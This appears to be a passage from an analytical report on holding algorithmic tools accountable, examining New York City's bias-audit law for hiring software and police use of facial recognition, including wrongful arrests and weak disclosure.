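The city replied that its latest register contained a record number of tools. This is true but doesn't answer the auditor's complaint, because a growing list can still be incomplete. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the law required the city to create by June 2026, is supposed to evaluate the risks of city tools and take complaints. City officials said during the summer that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but they had announced nothing further when the audit came out.

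### How much compulsion achieved

Britain provides the best evidence that a duty to publish works, because the same government used the same register before and after publication became mandatory. NASA's jump from 18 entries to 425 suggests that the wording of the duty also matters, since the agency was using AI in much the same way in both years. New rules did not quickly produce full lists in either country. British departments needed nearly two years and a team to help them, and Homeland Security was still omitting facial recognition several years after the first federal order.

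Requiring agencies to publish information has done less to improve its quality. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers reported that many were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). The US Department of Veterans Affairs gave less detail about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024, Friedler told FedScoop, although it was still legally required to keep an inventory. She thought the department might still be taking the same care, but said the missing detail made her much less confident that it was.

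Oversight officials and journalists found the worst gaps in the registers. An inspector general found the missing facial recognition system, journalists revealed the phone app, and a state auditor established that New York's list was incomplete. All of them could learn about a tool without waiting for the agency to declare it. Most companies face no comparable scrutiny, and few have to list their AI tools publicly. New York City employers that must publish bias audits of their hiring software are an exception, though each decides for itself whether the law covers the software it uses.

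## A legal audit duty tested in the field: New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance*. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. The law offers one of the few chances to see what deployers do when they are legally required to test their AI and publish the results.

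### What employers have to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and any others on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

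Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. If the city counted violations by candidate, an employer that did not notify 1,000 applicants could in theory owe more than $1 million, well above the $547,500 a year that *Null Compliance* calculated from one violation a day. The law does not make clear whether to count by candidate or by day.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and must name the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. They can put the notice in the job advertisement, send it by mail or email, or post it on their website. They must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but they don't have to offer one.

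Whether any of this applies depends on how the employer uses the software. The law covers tools that produce a score, ranking or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department's rules reduce that phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement

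The law covers an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the CV and the interview 30% each, but not one that uses the same software and weighs the score and the interview equally. While the department was still drafting the rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from the research institute Data & Society, objected that this coverage was narrower than the council had intended. Some of the institute's researchers later worked on *Null Compliance*. The law also does not apply when software searches a database for people to invite to apply, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), because those people have not applied yet.

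### The impact ratio

The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects people, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 women and 500 men apply, and the tool advances 100 of the women (25%) and 150 of the men (30%). The impact ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

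A ratio of 0.83 is just above the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Such a rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, whether four-fifths or any other figure. The city's rules include a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The department's guidance confirms that the law doesn't require employers to do anything in response to an audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

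For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a disparity. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 540 men and 460 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer then interviews only the top 200, and these are 117 men and 83 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.71, but the published audit would show only the 0.85.

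### The search for audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, as described in *Null Compliance*. They acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

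They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The 5% figure is probably too high for New York employers in general. The researchers drew their sample at random from a pool of 511 employers, but they had added 14 employers to that pool because an earlier search had found their audits. Chance alone would put about 11 of these in the sample, more than half of the 18 employers found with audits. Most of the pool consisted of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so we can also learn little from the sample about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

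The students may have missed some documents, since the audits were hard to find even for people trained to look for them. In unsuccessful searches, they clicked through an average of 19 pages. They did not submit applications, so they could not have seen any notices that employers sent only to applicants. The count of notices is therefore less informative than the count of audits, which employers must make public.

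### Null compliance

Nobody knows how many of these employers the law covered, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The 14 published audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did. *Null Compliance* defines its title term as a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law, because they cannot see whether the law applies.

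The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing. Some are innocent and some are not.

| Why an outsider finds no audit or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
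| It has an audit but thinks publishing is too risky | Yes |
| It sends the notice by post or email | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which the researchers could not check. Some employers seem to have misunderstood when the law applies. A few stated on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them. One published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

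Null compliance also prevents unraveling. An applicant who finds no audit cannot reasonably assume the worst, because many employers don't use such a tool and so don't need an audit.

### Why the published results look so good

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, since some used the same audit as their vendor. Of the 386 impact ratios in these reports, only nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (The study elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match.)

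Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, although the tools with posted audits may be as fair as those audits suggest. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The researchers knew of one employer that had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. The employer did not reply when they asked about the removal, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

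Employers have a good reason to withhold bad audit results, because the law makes them calculate the numbers a lawyer would want for a discrimination lawsuit against them.

That risk has since changed. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes the Trump administration as attacking disparate-impact protection, the part of civil rights law that covers practices that unfairly disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this law. Employers may now worry less about federal regulators. But publishing a low ratio is still risky because New York State has amended its own human rights law to address disparate impact (JD Supra, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*).

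### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Two of the researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but they have published their data and code for anyone to check.

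Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, though an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all of this software scores or ranks people, so these figures can't show how many companies broke the law.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That figure counts audits, while the earlier study's nine out of 386 counts individual ratios. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small number of low ones can be spread across a large share of audits. The nine in the earlier study, for example, could have come from nine of its 13 reports. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were for race, or for race and sex combined, rather than sex alone.

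The larger problem was that many of the audits, including some that followed the rules, could not have revealed bias reliably. In 83% of them, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in a few, applicants who had not given it far outnumbered those who had. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation, and the city does not allow them to guess the missing information.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If x applicants are of unknown sex, the lowest possible selection rate for women is

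women selected ÷ (women who applied + x)

which assumes that all the unknown applicants were women and that the tool rejected every one. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 100 of 400 women. With another 100 applicants of unknown sex, the rate for women could be as low as 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. If the tool had advanced all 100 of them, the ratio would instead rise to 1.33.

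If the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this extreme assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That figure is more realistic, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty in a document that is supposed to reassure applicants.

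Auditors may also use invented data, called test data, if an employer has too little of its own. About 16% of the reports used test data, and the city sets no standards for it. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that produced exactly the same selection rate for every group, so neither measured how the tool treats real people.

Even when an audit uses real data, the data may come from other employers' applicants. An employer that contributed its own data, or is using the tool for the first time, can rely on an audit that pools data from many employers. There is no minimum contribution, and the employers don't need to be hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer.

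Pooling results across jobs can hide serious disparities. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For one job the tool picks 60 men and 30 women, and for the other it picks 30 men and 60 women. The impact ratio is 0.5 in each job, but 1.0 when the auditor combines the two jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

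Many employers also seem to have stopped after one audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have broken the law, stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it, so null compliance affects even those who once complied.

### The state audits the enforcer

The department relied on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that it had not received many. She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

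Six months later, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A business blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the figure as 9 of 12 calls and says the department received only two complaints in the two years. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

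The low number of complaints is therefore a very poor measure of how many employers were breaking the law. In its guidance, the department even asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an employer that ignores the notice rule will not have given them that information.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none of them proved, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way the companies had posted the results. The 32 came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which included only employers with published audits, so they were among the companies most likely to be obeying the law.

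Timko and Schmidt write that the department had a formal procedure for such reviews and access to the city's technology experts, but largely used neither. They also report that the law allows the department to look for violations without waiting for complaints, whereas *Null Compliance* had stated that it had no power to do so. If the Comptroller is right, passive enforcement was partly the department's own choice.

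The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, examine published audits more carefully, monitor whether employers renew them each year, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Without a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the department would not have found widespread non-compliance even if it existed.

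DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which did the audits for about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Both firms gain business if employers expect stricter enforcement, so their predictions of it deserve more caution than their accounts of what the Comptroller found.

The city shows some signs of a crackdown. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In February the department inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them, according to NYC Department of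 Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). That campaign targeted predatory agencies and did not concern bias audits, but it shows that the department can act on a whole industry without waiting for complaints. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

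It is not yet clear whether any of this has led to fines under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller's staff found that such actions had been rare. The New York City Council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees in *Local Law No. 25*.

### Did the mandate fail, or only this version of it?

A sceptic could conclude that audit mandates don't work. The law carried fines, yet a year and a half after enforcement began, researchers could find only 44 audit reports, many of them uninformative. Employers with bad results could avoid publishing them, and those that did publish often did so in ways that no applicant could use.

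The other explanation is that this law was easy to avoid. Employers decided for themselves whether it covered them, the city waited for complaints from people who had no way of knowing they had grounds to complain, and publishing a bad result was riskier than breaking the law. The expected fine was also close to zero for the first two years. On this view, New York has not yet tested what an enforced audit duty would do.

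The evidence so far favours the second explanation. Gujarat's pollution audits were always compulsory, but they became far more honest after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. New York lets employers and vendors choose the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors. But the law's weaknesses were not simply accidents. Research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying helped narrow the definition of a covered tool. The city also gave enforcement to a department that had no expertise and received no extra money. If legislators usually produce audit laws this way, the sceptic is right about most of the mandates they will pass.

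The law also had some effect without being enforced. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether. One employer that replied to the Cornell researchers said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This fits the experiment in which managers planned to use less AI after reading about regulation. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased than it was, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

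The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to inspect a random sample of employers that have not published an audit and ask which tools they use and how much weight the scores carry. If the city inspected 200 of them and found that 190 had no covered tool, compliance was much better than it looked. If 100 did have one, many employers were ignoring the law, and the city could test whether enforcement changes that. It could warn a randomly chosen half of a group of employers that inspectors were coming, then count how many in each half had posted an audit six months later. If the warned employers posted no more audits than the others, even after the city had fined some of them, the sceptic would have a strong case.

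The city could measure how much the fear of lawsuits matters by asking auditors how many audits they have completed and comparing the total with the number employers have posted. A large gap would suggest that employers are withholding results. Legislators could also try a safe harbour, a rule that published ratios cannot be used against the employer in court. If employers then published many more low ratios, that would show that legal risk had kept them from doing so. A serious drawback is that applicants who had suffered discrimination would lose some of their best evidence.

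Levine's more active department will provide a cruder test. If researchers repeat the Cornell search and find many more audits, enforcement is a plausible reason, but the department's budget, its leadership and federal discrimination policy have all changed at about the same time. More audits also would not show that hiring had become fairer. To find that out, researchers would need to follow the same tool at the same employer over several years, and most published audits omit the date the employer started using the tool.

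## Facial recognition under self-written rules: records from police and shops

Most American police departments that use facial recognition follow only rules they wrote themselves, whereas New York City employers must by law test their hiring software. No federal law regulates the practice, and only seven states explicitly required police to disclose its use as of January 2025, according to the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Many departments nonetheless have policies that treat a face match as only an investigative lead and require officers to find other evidence before arresting anyone. Outsiders can sometimes use arrest records to check whether officers found that evidence.

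### From photograph to arrest

A typical case goes through seven steps:

1. An officer uploads a probe photograph, often a still from a security camera.
2. The software converts the face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face in a gallery. The gallery may contain mug shots, driving licence photographs or, at the company Clearview AI, billions of images from social media and public websites.
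3. The software returns the most similar faces, usually as a ranked list of candidates.
4. An officer or an image examiner picks one candidate or rejects them all.
5. Officers look for corroboration, as many departments' own policies require.
6. Officers may put his photograph in a line-up and show it to a witness.
7. Officers arrest him, sometimes after a judge has approved a warrant.

The software allows an officer to skip the fifth step and go straight from the list of candidates to consulting a witness or making an arrest.

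The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) explains that scientists have not agreed on how similar two faces must be to count as a match, so vendors differ in how many candidates they show. In an Ohio assault case, Clearview's results included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon. The company points out that its first two results showed the man who later pleaded guilty.

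Some programs also give a score, which is easy to misread. A system in Florida rated an innocent man named Dillon a "93% match" for someone who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. That figure measures how similar the two sets of numbers are, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. It does not mean there is a 93% chance that the software has found the right man.

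The chance that a search finds the right man depends on how many photos police search and whether his is among them. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, and police search 250,000 mug shots, roughly the number in the St. Louis area's system. The search will return 2.5 innocent people on average. If the culprit's photo is in the system and the program finds it, he will be one of three or four candidates. If his photo isn't there, police will get much the same kind of list, but every candidate will be innocent.

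### How a candidate becomes a suspect

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform outside St. Louis. Months later, a transit detective ran a blurry still of one attacker, who was wearing a hood and a surgical mask, through the area's mug shot system. The system's manual calls for a high-quality image. The city's policy describes results as "nonscientific" and forbids officers to use them as the only basis for a decision. The detective chose Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the platform, from the candidates the system returned.

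Officers then showed the victim six photographs. He had a brain injury from the attack, told them he remembered very little, and first pointed to another man. One officer encouraged him to picture the last two men in a stocking cap, and when he chose Gatlin, the officer said "Okay!" and had him sign the photo. The detective later agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint. A judge eventually threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

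One likely cause is automation bias, or blind trust in software. In a 2012 study cited by the Washington Post, a University College London researcher found that fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of a computer's list. Police reports contain signs of similar trust, such as an officer calling an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In Gatlin's case, the victim's first choice should have counted against the software's suggestion, but the officers kept going until he agreed with it. Automation bias may not be the whole explanation. Detectives also led witnesses before they had this software, and the judge thought the detective was too eager to solve the case.

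Even when nobody steers the witness, a line-up is a poor check on a face search, because the software picked out the suspect for looking like the culprit. In a fair line-up of six, a witness who is guessing picks an innocent suspect one time in six. The risk is higher after a face search, because police normally choose the other five only to fit a general description, such as a tall man in his thirties with a beard. In a brief for another wrongful arrest case, the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, argued that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive.

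A judge who reviews a warrant can catch such mistakes, but only if officers provide the relevant facts. In Dillon's case, officers in Jacksonville Beach showed his photograph in a line-up and then applied for a warrant. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), they left out the poor quality of the probe photograph, his physical differences from the suspect, and a search of licence plate records indicating that his vehicles had not been in the county around that time. The suspect was reportedly a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of Florida.

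The sheriff's office that runs the search system blamed the officers for the wrongful arrest. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office said the arrest reflected "a people problem" and argued that the system's results are never "matches". The office had made the city's police agree to train officers before they used the system. If the sheriff is right about who was at fault, the case illustrates how little a vendor or host agency can achieve by putting conditions on access and leaving users to follow them.

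### Arrests without corroboration

The Washington Post used contracts, news reports and public records requests to find police departments that use facial recognition. Of the 23 departments with detailed records, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence. In most cases, these arrests broke the department's own policy.

The 65% is a share of departments, not of arrests, so a department that made one arrest without evidence counts the same as one that did so every week. In Florence, Kentucky, for example, the reporters found four such arrests. Departments with something to hide may also have withheld their records. Departments that keep poor records could not have provided good ones, and they may investigate poorly too.

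Some of the departments might also dispute that they broke their rules. The count appears to include cases in which officers showed a witness the suspect's photo and did nothing else to link him to the crime. A detective could honestly regard that as corroboration. Gatlin's arrest arguably satisfied a rule against using a match as the "sole basis" for a decision, since a witness had also picked him. A department that wants officers to find evidence such as a phone record or a fingerprint has to write that into its policy and have someone check the file before the arrest.

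Officers in some departments judged matches by eye, and several departments told the reporters that officers can tell whether two photographs show the same person. The prosecutor in Florence said police should be free to use common sense. But people are not very good at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike, according to Clare Garvie, a researcher who trains defence lawyers on the subject.

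The basic police work that officers skipped was often easy. The investigation covered eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search. According to *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025), officers did not check alibis in six of the cases and did not collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and contradictory evidence in two. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

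Seven of the eight were Black. Part of the reason may be that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men, according to federal tests in 2019. Mug shot galleries can add to the problem, because people whom police arrest more often are more likely to be in them.

Eight cases cannot show how common wrongful arrests are, and the known total has grown. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put it at over a dozen, while Dillon's lawyers counted more than two dozen since 2019 (Minor, 2026, *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*). *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (Action News Jax, 2026) describes a North Carolina man who spent more than 50 days in jail over a Jacksonville crime he did not commit. A Tennessee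 woman who spent six months in jail is suing over her arrest, alleging that North Dakota police treated a match as probable cause (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Police may be making more of these mistakes, or lawyers and reporters may have become better at finding them.

Florence's policy, under which a face match could not establish a suspect's identity on its own, has since come up in court. Alain Vizcay Osorio sued a Florence detective who had arrested him for check fraud after a match, although he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing,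 and the court has not decided whether he is liable. If other judges agree, the Constitution will require police to corroborate matches, a rule that departments had already written for themselves but often failed to enforce.

### What defendants find out

Defendants cannot challenge a face search they do not know about. In a 2024 investigation, the Washington Post found that the vast majority of the defendants or lawyers it reached did not know police had used facial recognition. The Post spent six months requesting records from more than 100 departments that had publicly acknowledged using the technology. More than 40 provided some data, and 30, in 15 states, provided arrest reports and warrants from more than 1,000 cases over four years. The reporters then searched court files for any mention of the software and contacted defendants or their lawyers.

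The reporters could not reach everyone, so officers may have told some defendants without recording it in public documents. The 70 or so departments that provided no arrest records may be better or worse. But the police documents are strong evidence that some officers hid the searches. In Evansville, Indiana, police wrote that they had recognised a man from his tattoos, hair and old booking photos. A Louisiana detective swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had led him to Quran Reid, but the source was a face search. Reid lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail before the case collapsed, partly because he has a mole on his face that the thief did not have.

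The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to every facial recognition result telling officers not to document the lead. A senior officer said that state law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure and that the department would reveal the source if someone asked in a criminal case. But defendants who don't know about a search have little reason to ask.

Five departments defended not disclosing facial recognition searches, saying in effect that detectives use many databases and do not list them all in a report. This is a reasonable argument when the search is only the start of an investigation. If a tip leads police to a man's house and they find the stolen goods there, the goods are the evidence against him and the tip hardly matters. The argument fails when officers find nothing else, because the case then rests entirely on the search result and whatever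 it prompted a witness to say. Secrecy is therefore hardest to justify in departments that skip corroboration, which also have the most to lose from disclosure.

A law may make police more likely to disclose their use of facial recognition. Police in Arvada, Colorado, supplied documents showing that they had disclosed every use since the state began requiring it in 2022. However, this evidence comes from only one department, which chose to provide the documents.

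Miami has unusually good figures because its police have logged the results of their searches since 2020.

| Miami police, over about four years | Number |
|---|---|
| Face searches | 2,500 |
| Arrests in those investigations | At least 186 |
| Convictions | More than 50 |
| People arrested who learned of the search | 1 in 16, or about 12 |

The department objected that officers had sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but did not say how often. Even if officers had used it for other purposes in half of the arrests, and all 12 people who learned of the search were in the other half, police would have told only about 13% of the people they identified with the software.

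In January 2024, Miami's assistant police chief told a congressional panel that his department was the first to be completely transparent about facial recognition. In July, after seeing the reporters' findings, he acknowledged that officers may not always have told prosecutors about searches. He promised to give prosecutors information on every past and future search and to train officers to mention searches in incident reports. Prosecutors told all local police departments to do the same, but would not commit to reviewing the 186 cases. No statute required any of this, but the promise came only after outsiders had compared the department's logs with court files. Keeping those logs exposed Miami to embarrassment that a department without logs could have avoided more easily.

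A correct facial recognition match can still lead to a wrongful arrest if officers don't check what the footage shows. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in July 2024 after Miami police accused him of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check. The software had correctly identified him in the bank's video, but the bank had sent the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch on the same day. Disclosure would not have protected him, but looking at his bank account or the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

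### Federal agents without training

Federal agencies employ specialists in privacy and ethics, but they still allowed thousands of facial recognition searches without first requiring training, a basic safeguard. GAO audited seven agencies in the Homeland Security and Justice departments. Six reported a total of about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, and staff ran about 60,000 of these before their agency required any training in facial recognition. The true total is higher because the FBI could not count all its searches and Customs and Border Protection could not count any.

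No federal law required the training. Three agencies ran about 7,700 searches between them without headquarters knowing, because staff had signed up for free trial accounts. GAO (2021) had already urged agencies to track which outside systems their employees used, but one of the three, the firearms bureau ATF, has still only partly done so.

The audit also allows a rough comparison between a recommendation and an internal rule. The FBI only recommended training, and about 5% of the employees who had used one service had completed any training. Homeland Security Investigations, which handles cross-border crime, made training compulsory in March 2021. Over the next year, 91 of its 106 users (86%) completed it before searching. The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's effect, because the FBI's course took 24 hours and the compulsory ones took about four and a half. Despite the rule, 15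 untrained people ran 569 searches, a fifth of the total, and officials didn't know this until the auditors compared training records with search records.

GAO cannot force agencies to follow its advice, but it reports to Congress and publishes what each agency has done in response. The agencies accepted all ten of its recommendations and had carried out seven by July 2026, according to GAO. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. Homeland Security Investigations now checks every year that account holders have been trained. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and created a course for future users. The three open recommendations all concern privacy requirements, two at the Justice Department and one at Homeland Security.

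An agency can also easily withdraw a policy it adopted on its own. A 2023 Department of Homeland Security directive set out how officials should approve face recognition systems and said that a match should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies* reports that the directive disappeared from the department's website in February 2025. Officials called this routine website maintenance. But Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that, according to staff at a federal privacy oversight board, the department had not clarified whether the directive still applied.

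The department later approved Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers had used for months before it appeared in the department's AI inventory. WIRED reviewed records showing that the department approved the app after removing its limits on facial recognition, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. By February 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used the app 100,000 times in the field.

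### Crimes solved

Police have good reasons to want this technology. In one case GAO describes, investigators took a man's face from images of child sexual abuse and ran it through a face-search service. One possible match led to a public social media profile, and further investigation led to an arrest and a 35-year prison sentence. In another, agents were looking for someone who had set fire to a police vehicle in Philadelphia. The profile of one possible match included his phone number, so they obtained a warrant for the phone's location data, which placed him at the scene, and he confessed.

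These investigators treated the match as a lead and then found evidence that did not depend on the man's face. Federal investigators did the same after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, using location data and social media posts. Their investigation produced more than 1,200 convictions. Seeking corroboration does not seem to stop police from solving serious crimes, although federal investigators have more time and money than a detective with many shoplifting cases.

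It is much harder to say how many crimes police would have failed to solve without the software. Agencies pick their best cases as examples, and a conviction after a search does not show that the search was necessary. Miami's logs contain more than 50 convictions from 2,500 searches, but some of those suspects were already known to their victims. A department could get a better answer by recording its detectives' leads before each search.

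### Milwaukee's ban

For two or three years, police in Milwaukee asked other agencies to run face searches for them, without any internal procedure. They never bought a system of their own. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the public began to learn about the searches in April 2025, when the department proposed giving the company Biometrica 2.5 million booking photos in exchange for access to its software. In May, 11 members of the city council wrote to the police chief to object, and the city's Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against the technology.

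Finding out how police had used facial recognition took longer. The ACLU of Wisconsin waited five months for a reply to a records request and threatened to sue. The Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that Milwaukee police then said they did not track requests for searches in individual investigations. The ACLU later learned of 18 investigations. It also looked at 16 cases that police had presented to city officials as examples, and in a handful of them the police reports did not mention facial recognition. The department chose these examples itself, so its other reports are unlikely to be more complete.

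On February 5, 2026, more than 60 residents attended a hearing of the city's Fire and Police Commission. Many were worried about wrongful arrests and about federal immigration agents getting the data. The police chief said he was drafting a policy slowly to gather opinions. Under questioning, an inspector admitted that officers were still using the technology. The next day, the department announced that it would "voluntarily" ban all use of facial recognition and stop trying to acquire it.

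The word is accurate in a narrow sense, because state legislators had taken away the commission's power to set police policy and no law obliged the chief to act. But according to Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, he had faced almost a year of opposition, and the commission and the council were ready to step in if he did not act. The county sheriff also dropped a preliminary agreement with Biometrica, though it is unclear whether the protests were the reason. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect self-regulation to work this way, with restraint following a credible threat.

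The ban lasts only until the department finishes its policy. The chief can lift it himself, and he has suggested that the technology will almost inevitably become part of police work. The police union opposes the ban, arguing that it puts residents and officers in danger. The ban does not help people whom police have already identified. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that in September, Milwaukee County prosecutors were still pursuing cases that had involved face searches, and that it was uncertain whether police had always told the defence about the searches.

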